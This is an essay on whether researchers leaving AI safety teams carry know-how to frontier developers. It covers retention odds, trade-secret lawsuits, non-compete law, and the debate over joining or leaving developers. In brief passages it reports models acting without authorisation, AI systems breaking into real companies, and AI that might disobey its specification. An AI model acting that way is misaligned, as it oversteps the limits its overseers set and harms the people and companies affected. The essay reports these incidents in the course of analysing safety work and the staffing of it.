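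### The chance of losing someone from a team of ten

Even a good retention rate leaves a small team likely to lose somebody. Let *r* be the chance that a given member is still there after two years, and *n* the number of people in the team. If each person's decision is independent of everyone else's, then:

P(at least one leaves) = 1 − *r*ⁿ

At Anthropic's retention rate of 80 per cent, a team of ten has an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of losing at least one member within two years, and will lose two on average.

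Now let *d* be the share of leavers who join a frontier developer. Each member's chance of both leaving and joining one is (1 − *r*) × *d*, which gives:

P(at least one joins a developer) = 1 − (1 − (1 − *r*) × *d*)ⁿ

If a quarter of leavers do so, each member has a 5 per cent chance of making such a move, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The quarter is an assumption, because nobody has measured this share for an independent safety organisation. The table shows the results for other values. In the table, 67 per cent is OpenAI's retention rate, and 60 per cent is the share of DeepMind's departing researchers and engineers who went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI.

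| Team size | Two-year retention | Leavers who join a developer | Chance that someone leaves | Chance that someone joins a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 25% | 67% | 23% |
| 10 | 80% | 25% | 89% | 40% |
| 10 | 67% | 25% | 98% | 58% |
| 10 | 80% | 60% | 89% | 72% |
| 30 | 80% | 25% | 99.9% | 79% |

The first two rows also show how much compartmentalisation helps. If five people know a secret instead of ten, the chance that one of them takes it to a developer falls from 40 to 23 per cent.

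The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that people leave independently of one another. Colleagues react to the same events and often follow one another. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-modelling system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two researchers who had worked on AlphaFold with him soon did the same. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that more people than usual were leaving DeepMind to start companies and "bringing some of their friends with them". Kokotajlo thought that the OpenAI staff who left in 2024 had each given up individually, but they were all responding to changes at the same company.

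When people leave in groups, a team is less likely to lose anyone but loses more people when it does. If the team of ten consists of five pairs of friends who always move together, the chance of losing somebody falls from 89 to 67 per cent, and the chance that somebody joins a developer falls from 40 to 23 per cent. If all ten would only leave together, the chances fall to 20 and 5 per cent. The average number of leavers is two in every case. Group departures are especially bad for an employer that has divided a secret among several people, because colleagues who leave together can combine what they know in their next job.

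## What knowledge a departing researcher takes along, and what contracts can hold back

A researcher who leaves an AI safety team can take knowledge in three forms. They can copy files, such as source code or model weights, to a memory stick or a private cloud account. They may also remember specific secrets, such as a training method that works or the date of an unannounced release. Finally, they will keep their tacit knowledge, the know-how that no document records, such as which approaches fail and which disappointing results deserve another month's work.

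Files are the easiest for an employer to protect, because computers can log who copied what. An employer can forbid a departing researcher to reveal a specific secret, but may never find out if they do. Tacit knowledge is the hardest to hold back, since people use it without noticing. Suppose a researcher spends two years trying to train models not to hide their abilities, and then joins a developer. When a colleague there proposes an experiment, she says she doubts it will work. Her doubt comes from three failures in her old job, which she may not recall. She has copied nothing and revealed no secret, but her new employer still saves several weeks.

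### How hiring moves know-how between firms

Economists have found signs of this transfer in other industries. Stoyanov and Zubanov (2012), in *Productivity Spillovers across Firms through Worker Mobility*, followed people who moved between manufacturing firms in Denmark. Firms that hired from more productive firms were more productive a year later. The average firm gained about 0.35 per cent a year, or roughly £350,000 for a firm that produces £100 million of goods. The gain was larger when the recruits were better educated or more skilled. Some of it may come from the recruits' general ability rather than from know-how they brought with them, because productive firms may employ abler people.

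*Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) used patents to trace what engineers did after moving from American to foreign companies. Know-how was more likely to spread when an engineer's expertise was far from what the new employer already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the employer's main field. If this holds in AI, a frontier developer would learn little from one more specialist in training large models, and more from someone whose old team had pursued an unusual approach. Safety organisations that look for alternatives to the developers' methods, as MIRI did, employ such people.

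Neither study can settle how much a developer gains from hiring one safety researcher. Patents leave out what a company keeps secret, and an average over thousands of factory workers would hide the effect of a rare recruit who brought one crucial idea. Yudkowsky considers such a case when he guesses that leaked ideas could cut the labour of building an AGI to a tenth.

### Epoch AI and Mechanize

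The best-known dispute about people leaving an organisation linked to AI safety was largely about tacit knowledge. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI announced Mechanize, a company that would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to teach AI systems to do people's jobs. Its declared aim was "the full automation of the economy". On its website, the company called the market "absurdly large", noting that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*).

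Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI, a non-profit, in 2022. It studies what drives progress in AI, forecasts the effects on the economy and society, and builds benchmarks (standard tests of what AI systems can do). Open Philanthropy had given it millions of dollars. People who fear rapid AI progress use Epoch's work, though people who hope to profit from that progress can use it too. Someone who has spent three years studying what AI systems cannot yet do is well placed to sell the training data that would teach them to do it.

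Dyos reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, called Besiroglu a "traitor". Another critic argued more carefully, on a forum for effective altruists, that a forecasting organisation needs staff who disagree about the risk from AI, because they correct one another's biases, and needs outsiders to talk to it freely. Both become harder if the least worried staff might use what they hear to start a company that speeds up AI. Funders would also have more reason to hesitate. The critic concluded that such organisations should take more care over whom they hire.

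More careful hiring would not have kept Besiroglu out, however, because he had been Epoch's associate director since it was announced. Epoch had also not promised to employ only people who feared AI. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, said that its staff held a range of views and that this helped them work out what would happen. Sevilla had grown more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more, and Barnett had long been open about his unorthodox opinions. Epoch publicly wished the founders well, and Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for about a month after the announcement, which suggests that Epoch did not regard them as a threat to its secrets.

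In the online arguments that followed, nobody identified a promise the three had broken or a confidential fact they had used. Barnett said he had never redirected money meant for slowing AI down, the new company had separate funding, and it did not plan on "meaningfully making use of" benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs. One critic replied that the word "meaningfully" gave him a lot of latitude. Another thought Barnett's knowledge of trends in AI must have helped him decide that such a company could make money. Barnett and the second critic may both be right, because Barnett was denying that he had taken Epoch's products, while the critic was complaining about his judgement, which he would take to any job.

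Some of the anger came from donors' expectations. Epoch had advertised for donations and staff on the same effective altruism forum, where many readers assume that AI is dangerous. In February 2023 it was raising money to last until September 2025. One reader asked whether an organisation whose views change in the meantime should offer to return unspent donations, but acknowledged that the donors may have received the research they paid for.

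The strongest reply to the critics was that the rule they seemed to want was too broad. Most people can follow a narrow rule, such as the one that stops doctors revealing patients' records. It is much harder to follow a general rule that nobody may use what they learn against the interests of whoever taught them. Such a rule would also bind people who left OpenAI because they thought it reckless and then drew on their experience to criticise it. When pressed, one critic said that the real offence was recklessly speeding up AI. That is an objection to what Mechanize does, and it would apply just as much to founders who had never worked at Epoch.

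The reply does not rule out asking new staff for a narrower promise, such as not selling training data to developers for a year after leaving. Several readers pointed out that lawyers and company insiders accept limits on how they use information, and that professions often write such rules after someone has done what the rules would have forbidden. Epoch had apparently not asked its staff for such a promise, so they could not have broken one.

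A promise could also narrow the range of people who apply. One of Mechanize's founders thought AGI was 30 to 40 years away. An Epoch employee thought that relying on forecasts from committed safety advocates would create an "intellectual bubble". An organisation that hired only people who expected dangerous AI soon would tend to forecast the same. One suggestion was to hire people of all opinions but agree in advance what conduct would count as a betrayal. A sceptic answered that any norm strong enough to stop people from founding a start-up would also drive away independent minds.

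Mechanize soon narrowed its aim to automating software engineering. It builds environments for reinforcement learning, in which an AI system practises a task and is rewarded for success. TechCrunch, citing two unnamed sources, reported that the company was already working with Anthropic (*Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents*, 2025). If so, expertise that a non-profit had helped develop reached a frontier developer within months through an ordinary sale, with no known leak.

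### Thefts of files

The cases that reach court tend to involve copied files, which give prosecutors and companies the evidence they need. The most fully tested case is that of Linwei Ding, whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department, he uploaded files on Google's AI technology between about May 2022 and May 2023. Prosecutors said he pasted material into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and sent those to a private account. The files described the chips and software Google uses to train large models, and the government treated more than 100 of the documents as trade secrets.

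Ding's lawyers argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret. One told the jury that "you can be a bad employee" without committing a crime, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). In January 2026 the jury took three hours to convict him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government.

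In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. Prosecutors had not shown that any of Ding's colleagues in China were connected with the government, or that he meant to give it the secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stood. Each carried up to ten years in prison, but on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Ding is appealing, and in October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

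The case against Xuechen Li is less advanced. Li was one of the first engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. He sold about $7 million of xAI shares and resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI sued him in August 2025, alleging that he had uploaded its entire code base to a personal account and had admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). The FBI had searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. A judge then barred him from working for OpenAI until xAI confirmed that its material had been deleted, and OpenAI withdrew its offer. Li denies wrongdoing, and the suit against him was still open in June 2026, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

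xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. Eight of its staff had left for OpenAI at around the same time, and xAI accused a second engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, of copying source code before he went. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had described what its former employees did and not what OpenAI did. A revised version concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed that too in June, this time without permission to try again. She considered it routine to ask candidates about previous projects, and wrote that a different ruling could expose employers to liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

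That ruling offers little reassurance to an employer worried about tacit knowledge. Job candidates want to impress, and in describing their best work to a panel of experts they can convey a lot without revealing any specific secret, so a developer could learn something even from candidates it doesn't hire.

Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July 2026 over confidential information about hardware. In October, OpenAI alleged that one of its former employees had given files on an unreleased AI product to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

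None of these people is known to have worked on a safety team. There appears to be no public, proven case of someone leaving a safety team and taking its secrets to a frontier developer. In the closest example from these lawsuits, xAI's list of allegedly stolen secrets included methods for making Grok safer, but these were a small part of a complete code base. Such cases may be rare, since safety teams publish much of their work and most of their staff presumably keep their word. But a small non-profit can seldom afford a lawsuit, and an employer that lost only tacit knowledge would have no missing files to alert it. The lack of cases is therefore fairly good evidence that safety researchers seldom steal large numbers of files, but poor evidence about how much tacit knowledge they take with them.

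### Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law

Most employers rely first on a confidentiality agreement, in which a worker promises not to reveal or keep certain information. Within legal limits, the agreement can cover whatever the two sides write into it. This suits a safety organisation because some information, such as Conjecture's interest in an outsider's published technique, may be dangerous without being commercially valuable. When Li left xAI, the company had him sign a second document certifying that he had returned or deleted its material. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of breaking both documents.

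Trade-secret law applies even without a signed promise, but it protects less. Under American federal law, the information must have economic value because it is not generally known, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Model weights and private training methods easily qualify, according to *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a guide from the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden. The model statute that most American states have adopted also covers failures, since a company's expensive discovery that a process does not work can be valuable to a rival. A safety team could therefore try to protect a written record of its failed approaches, but not the instincts its researchers developed from them.

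Some of the rules that limit who knows what inside an organisation also help in court. xAI cited the small group with access to Grok's code, its checks on unusual downloads and its employees' signed agreements as evidence that it had taken reasonable steps to protect its secrets. Conjecture's written lists of who knows each secret would serve the same purpose, but its preference for passing on details in speech would not, because courts increasingly expect a company to identify a stolen secret precisely, which is difficult if nobody wrote it down. A safety organisation that sued would also have to explain its secret to the court and to the other side's lawyers, who might work for the developer it feared.

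The table compares the protections, including non-compete clauses, which bar a leaver from working for a rival for a set time.

| What the leaver has | Confidentiality agreement | Trade-secret law | Non-compete clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Forbids keeping copies | Can punish improper copying, sometimes as a crime | Delays their use by a rival |
| Specific secrets in memory | Forbids revealing them | Applies if the owner can prove disclosure or use | Delays their disclosure at work |
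| Tacit knowledge | Rarely covers it | Rarely covers it | Delays its use by a rival |

When a departing researcher carries a secret in memory, the main difficulty is proving its misuse. Courts in some American states accept an argument, called inevitable disclosure, that a former employee's new job is so similar to the old one that they are bound to use the old employer's secrets. California courts reject it because it would turn any confidentiality agreement into a ban on working for competitors. A company suing in California must show that someone actually acquired, disclosed or used the secret by improper means.

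In older industries, a company can sometimes tell from outside that a rival is using its secrets, for example when the rival starts calling its customers or sells software with the same odd bugs. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the litigator Sarah Tishler, describes a 2019 case about self-driving cars. WeRide's former chief executive founded a competitor, which demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after another former WeRide employee left. An expert testified that nobody could have developed the technology independently that quickly. The competitor also mounted its radar at the front of the roof, as WeRide did and most other companies did not. The court found this evidence persuasive enough to grant an early order against the competitor.

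The same argument would be harder to make about a large language model. Every leading developer improves quickly, so a sudden advance proves little, and even the builders cannot fully explain how a model's abilities arise from its training. Beck Reed Riden observed that xAI's success against Li then hurt its case against OpenAI, because the court order kept Li from starting work there, so xAI could not plausibly argue that OpenAI had used anything he took. A safety organisation would probably prefer such an order to damages, since it cares more about stopping a dangerous idea from spreading than about being paid afterwards.

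### Non-compete clauses in California and Britain

Of the protections in the table, only a non-compete clause does much to hold back tacit knowledge, because it controls where people work rather than what they say. California voids almost all such clauses in employment contracts, except those tied to the sale of a business. OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and Redwood Research are all based there, so none of them can stop an ordinary employee from joining a competitor.

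English courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it is no broader than reasonably necessary to protect the employer's legitimate interests. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, reportedly uses clauses of six to twelve months for some AI researchers. It pays them their normal salaries while they do no work, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*. Since 2024 California has declared such clauses void wherever the employee signed them, but a researcher who moved from London to San Francisco could still face a lawsuit in England.

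Non-competes seem to reduce job moves, though not by much. In 1985 Michigan began to allow them, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old law. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, found that inventors there then changed employers about 8 per cent less often, compared with inventors in states that still did not enforce the clauses. The effect was stronger for inventors who specialised in a narrow technical field, as many AI researchers do. Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015. Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Locked In?*, found that job moves then rose by 11 per cent and the pay of new recruits by 4 per cent.

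For the team of ten in the earlier example, an 8 per cent reduction would lower the chance that someone joins a developer within two years only from about 40 to 38 per cent. The effect could be much larger for an employer that enforces its clauses strictly, because the Michigan figure averages over all inventors, including many who had signed no such clause. DeepMind uses these clauses, yet most of the researchers and engineers who left it in the year to autumn 2026 went to direct competitors. Nobody has published how many more would have gone without the clauses, or how many of those who went were bound by one.

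Non-competes can deter workers from leaving even where courts will not enforce them. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) draws on a survey of about 11,500 American workers. Those who had signed non-competes were less likely to move, and less likely to join a competitor when they did, even in states that do not enforce the clauses. Many gave the clause as a reason for turning down an offer. People who sign non-competes may differ from those who do not in ways a survey misses, but the result suggests that a promise can influence people who could safely break it. A safety organisation in California could not lawfully use non-competes this way, because the state also forbids employers to put void non-competes into contracts.

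The faster knowledge goes out of date, the more useful a delay is. If a developer's training methods lose half their value to rivals every six months, a year's wait removes three quarters of it. Such a wait makes sense for DeepMind, whose main concern is presumably its lead over competitors. A safety organisation that has found a dangerous idea gains less, because if nobody else finds the idea during that year, it will be just as dangerous when the leaver starts the new job.

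Paid waiting periods are also expensive for a non-profit. A team of ten that loses one person a year, and pays each leaver for twelve months, adds about a tenth to its salary bill. The safety field would also lose a year of each leaver's work, even if they were only moving to another safety team.

### Borrowing rules from government

During the argument over Mechanize, one participant proposed looking to governments, many of which restrict what officials may do for a limited time after they leave. These rules are meant partly to prevent abuse and partly to avoid the appearance of it, since the public cannot see whether a former regulator is using inside knowledge. The participant imagined a lawyer who trains for several years at an environmental group, then goes straight to a well-paid job with a timber company. Many people would think badly of the lawyer even if the lawyer revealed no secrets.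 The same participant would probably have cleared Barnett of breaking any such norm, but did not want others to conclude that no norm existed.

American rules for former federal officials would transfer poorly to safety organisations. A former official may never represent someone else before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that the official worked on personally and substantially. Senior officials may not lobby their old department for a year. These rules restrict dealings with the former employer, which were not the concern when Mechanize's founders left Epoch. Most former officials remain free to use their general expertise in a private job.

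British practice comes closer to what the critics wanted. For up to two years after leaving, civil servants, including UK AISI staff, may need approval for a new job, and the government can impose conditions such as a waiting period. A safety organisation could adapt this by asking staff to agree that, for a year after leaving, they will tell it before they join or found a company that sells to frontier developers, and will not work on the company's project closest to their old work. Notice alone would give the organisation a chance to remind them of their obligations.

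In California, however, courts have refused to enforce even partial bans on competing, so keeping a promise to stay away from a particular project would probably be voluntary. Former colleagues could criticise anyone who broke the promise, but Mechanize's founders went ahead despite plenty of criticism, even though they had made no such promise.

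## Whether a move to an AI developer is a loss for safety

Employers who try to keep researchers away from developers assume that such moves do harm, but many people who worry about AI disagree, at least when the researcher joins a developer's safety team. A reader of Muehlhauser's 2012 hiring plan suggested that a former colleague at Google could be useful there. Supporters of such moves now say that a developer's staff can study new models months before the public sees them, argue with the people who decide whether to release them, and build a safety method into the system, whereas an outsider can only publish the method and hope the developer adopts it.

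### Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, worked at Open Philanthropy for almost seven years and came to lead a team that investigated the dangers of advanced AI. In November 2025 he left to help Anthropic design its specification of the character and values it wants its model Claude to have. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains his decision and concedes a good deal to those who thought it was wrong.

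Carlsmith believed his background suited him unusually well to this work, but he was not sure the work was important. The greatest danger probably comes from AI systems that disobey their specification, and better wording will not help with those. A developer can easily write "do not take over the world", but building an AI that complies is hard. Carlsmith also thought, however, that an obedient AI could still cause a catastrophe by following badly chosen instructions, and that the content of a specification might affect how well a developer can train a model to obey it. He had written about frontier AI from a distance for years, and he hoped to learn what his proposals for alignment would involve in practice.

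Carlsmith thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure than he would have liked. A developer can test safety methods on the most capable models, set an example for its competitors and show the public evidence of danger from its own systems. The industry seemed worse to him when he imagined it without Anthropic, but he acknowledged that this thought experiment could mislead, because Anthropic's safety staff would be doing something else if the company did not exist. He was also wary of arguments that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing when this would badly damage its business.

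He also did not think people should work only for companies that do more good than harm. He thought that, as a first approximation, employees strengthen whatever their employer is already doing, but that one person's work can have the opposite effect. His evidence was mainly his intuition about people he knew, such as Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who worked on safety at Anthropic.

He went despite several other objections that he took seriously:

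- Anthropic already employed a large share of the people who work on AI safety. He accepted that he would add to this concentration, because he thought this particular job was better for him there than elsewhere.
- The company might restrict what he wrote. Before joining, he agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his own work there. He would regard it as a strong reason to leave if he could no longer write as he wished.
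- His new colleagues might change his opinions. He had already published many of them and planned to keep talking to people who disagreed with Anthropic, but he would not promise to learn nothing from his colleagues.
- People might trust the company more because he had joined it. He therefore wrote that the technology had at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human.

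Carlsmith thought a wiser world would not allow any company to build superintelligence with present knowledge. He did not conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone, since some of its competitors would continue. But he thought Anthropic should perhaps drop out of the race at some point, and wished he were more confident that it would do so.

A commenter asked what conditions would justify dropping out, and quoted an interview with Holden Karnofsky, who had also moved to Anthropic. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky had declined to name a level of capability at which a company should stop. If it was unclear whether an AI was dangerous, he would ask what a pause could achieve, and whether other companies would pause too or laugh. This approach may be sensible for a company, but an employee who adopts it has no fixed point at which to resign.

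### The case for staying outside

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made the opposite case in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to AI researchers, including those he had trained. He conceded that developers' staff have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought their safety efforts were not slowing the race enough, partly because those efforts sometimes conflicted with the aim of releasing the next model. He also rejected the argument that a responsible company must stay in the race to keep a worse one, or China, from winning, because he thought that no company, nor China or the United States, was ready to build such advanced AI safely.

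Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he founded in 2025, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He told readers that it needed "people like you", so he may overestimate how much good people could do by leaving. But Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, so a researcher who wants to leave a developer now has a well-funded alternative.

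In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas feared that society would lose the independent expertise it needs to govern AI. They had watched friends and colleagues leave universities for what they call the "Silicon Tower". They cited an OpenAI estimate that AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day worked by the company's median researcher, using models months ahead of those available to the public. This explains why outsiders struggle to keep up with developers, but it is also a strong reason for anyone who wants to understand AI to join one.

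A well-known critic who joins a developer also lends it credibility. Carlsmith acknowledged that his decision to join Anthropic was to some extent an endorsement, since he felt more comfortable there than he would have at some of its competitors. He wrote thousands of words about his reservations, but a legislator or job applicant is more likely to hear that he joined than to read them.

### Departures in autumn 2026

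Several people left developers around the time of Bengio's letter. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition makes every developer spend too little on safety. Benton thought a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, so he doubted that governments would be willing to restrain developers until outsiders could see what was happening. He hoped to show that independent checks were possible.

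Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team for METR at about the same time. He had turned down Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. He planned to study why alignment fails and whether existing safeguards are good enough. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) reported his warning that AI could cause immense harm within five years.

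In these two cases, know-how moved from developers to an organisation that checks their work. Someone who has worked on a company's safety team is likely to know which questions the company finds awkward. But an evaluator that hires such people has to watch for conflicts of interest, such as friendships with former colleagues and any shares they still hold.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would behave as well.

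David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in early October after three and a half years at the company. In an essay quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026), Robinson praised his former colleagues but judged that the company was not taking enough care as it hurried from launch to launch. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power stations, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. Trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", he wrote (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

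Robinson's case is the biggest problem for the argument that safety-minded people should join developers. He had a senior safety job, had been at OpenAI longer than most of its staff and thought well of his colleagues, yet he concluded that this was not enough. But these four people chose to explain themselves publicly, and safety staff who think they are doing good at a developer have less reason to do so, which makes their experience harder to find.

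### How much influence insiders have

Safety-minded staff do good through influence only if the company acts differently because of them. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) provides the best evidence that this sometimes happens. OpenAI researchers and other employees said they had helped to move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, a bill on independent audits in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised.

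The employees may be claiming too much credit. OpenAI said it based its positions on what it saw in its own technology, and people close to the companies told Curi that executives were also responding to a public backlash. The employees who had influence were also a small group of elite researchers whom the companies could hardly replace, some with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An ordinary member of a safety team has much less bargaining power, and OpenAI showed that its tolerance had limits when it dismissed three safety researchers that October.

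Insiders can also exert influence by doing their jobs, which include designing and running safety tests. Constantin reported that in autumn 2026 OpenAI cancelled the launch of a version of its Astra model after it failed the company's own tests. Employee pressure may also have helped to slow training. In July more than 1,300 staff at frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Partly in response, according to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation. But OpenAI began training a considerably more powerful model on 28 August.

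Other evidence is less encouraging. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he said his superalignment team had been "struggling for compute" (computing power), according to a Lawfare article. Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). If having many worried employees were enough to hold a company to its promises, Anthropic should have found this pledge especially hard to drop. But some of those employees may have supported the change, perhaps because they saw no point in Anthropic stopping alone.

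Safety-minded staff therefore seem able to delay a launch or shift a company's position on a bill, but they have not stopped OpenAI or Anthropic from building more powerful models. Bengio cares most about that decision, and it is the one Carlsmith was least willing to rely on.

Leaving can also have influence. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's announcement. Within days, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. AI systems had also recently broken into real companies, and the chief executives' own statements attracted attention too, so Coxon's resignation was only part of the cause. His warning also carried more weight because people who had stayed at Anthropic confirmed parts of it. Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that Coxon was right about how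 seriously staff took the danger, and Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, published a similar warning. If everyone who shared Coxon's fears had already left, nobody inside could have backed him up. Employees who stay can also object to a company's decisions many times, whereas they can resign only once.

The argument for joining a developer also depends on outsiders being unable to get the same access. According to IT之家, Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its models. If Anthropic keeps the promise and other developers follow, researchers will have less need to join a developer to study its models, but outsiders still will not attend the meetings where the developer decides what to do with those models.

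### Who would do the job instead

A researcher's move changes less than it seems to if someone equally good would have taken the job. Suppose she is choosing between a developer's safety team and an independent evaluator. Let *D* be the value of her safety work at the developer and *D*′ the value of what the next-best candidate would do there. Let *E* and *E*′ be the corresponding values at the evaluator. If the next-best candidates would otherwise do nothing useful for safety, then:

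Gain from joining the developer = (*D* − *D*′) − (*E* − *E*′)

A researcher who joins a developer instead of an evaluator can reduce the total value of safety work, even if her own work is worth more at the developer. For example, her work might be worth 100 at the developer and 60 at the evaluator, whose next candidate would contribute 30. If the developer's next candidate would contribute 90, her choice adds 10 at the developer and loses 30 at the evaluator, a net loss of 20. If the developer's next candidate would contribute only 40, the same choice is a net gain of 30.

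Nobody seems to have measured these quantities. The employers MATS interviewed were short of senior researchers, and a developer that pays several times as much as a non-profit probably has more good applicants. This suggests that a senior researcher is often harder to replace at the non-profit. Carlsmith's case may be an exception, because few people have spent years writing about the philosophy of AI risk and also want to apply it to a commercial product.

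Benton reported that many safety researchers at developers feel trapped because if they stop, "less conscientious people take their place". Whether that happens depends on how the company hires. If Anthropic's culture interviews work even moderately well, the company would often replace one worried researcher with another. The fear is better founded at a company that does not select for commitment.

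Bengio was addressing everyone at once. The company can replace one researcher who answers his call, but it probably cannot replace several hundred, and losing them would slow its work. If only the safety staff leave, though, the company will lose its strongest internal critics and keep most of the people who make its models more powerful. His advice therefore works best if many people follow it, including capabilities researchers. Carlsmith was considering one person's choice, so he could be right about his own move even if Bengio is right that a mass departure would do good.

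### Whether people change their minds

Money is the most obvious reason to expect a recruit's judgement to shift. In a comment on Carlsmith's post, a reader asked why he was comfortable taking shares in Anthropic when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest. He planned to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for security and his family, but said he might give them up later.

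An Anthropic employee replied that the value of their shares hardly affected their decisions. The employee worried more about being influenced by friends, a prestigious job and the wish not to hurt people's feelings. Another reader objected that people are often unaware of what sways them, and the employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to be convinced.

Even a plan to give money away can create a conflict of interest. Employees said Anthropic matches the shares they donate, and that relatively early staff get a three-to-one match on up to half of their holdings. An employee who intends to give a fortune to AI safety has an unselfish reason to want the company to prosper, and may act on it more readily than on greed.

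Carlsmith raised the possibility of paying safety staff entirely in cash, with total pay equal to that of other staff. This would remove much of the conflict of interest, although people can also fear losing a salary. He warned that paying safety staff less would make capabilities jobs more attractive to researchers who care about both safety and money.

Working at a developer does not seem to make people stop believing that AI is dangerous. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10 per cent. Marks wrote that more senior employees at AI developers were more concerned. Both chose to speak, and some worried employees may have become less worried without saying so. No one appears to have asked the same people about AI risk before they joined a developer and again a few years later.

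People may also keep believing in the danger but change their minds about how to respond to it. Coxon told Time magazine, in a passage quoted by Bengio, that Anthropic had an atmosphere of "almost resignation", in which people accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. A survey that asked them only how likely a catastrophe was would not detect this change.

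Bengio has said that for years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he wanted to carry on with work he loved. Giving up shares would not protect every recruit, since some may be similarly attached to their work. Before joining, a recruit could write down what would make them resign and leave a copy with a friend outside the company. Carlsmith's post partly does this, because anyone can compare his later conduct with what he wrote.

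### Safety jobs and capabilities jobs

The case for joining a developer is much weaker for a capabilities job than for a safety job, where researchers can hope to do good through the work itself. A capabilities researcher who fears AI has to hope that influence, donations or a later warning will outweigh the progress they help to make. Coxon could describe two companies from experience, but he had also spent three years helping to improve their models.

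Some capabilities researchers reply that somebody else would have done the same work. A researcher who says this cannot consistently also claim to be too valuable for the company to ignore. The reply may be true of an engineer with many equally able rivals, but then the company has little reason to listen to that engineer's concerns. The elite researchers in Curi's account have influence because they are hard to replace, so their work probably does speed up the race.

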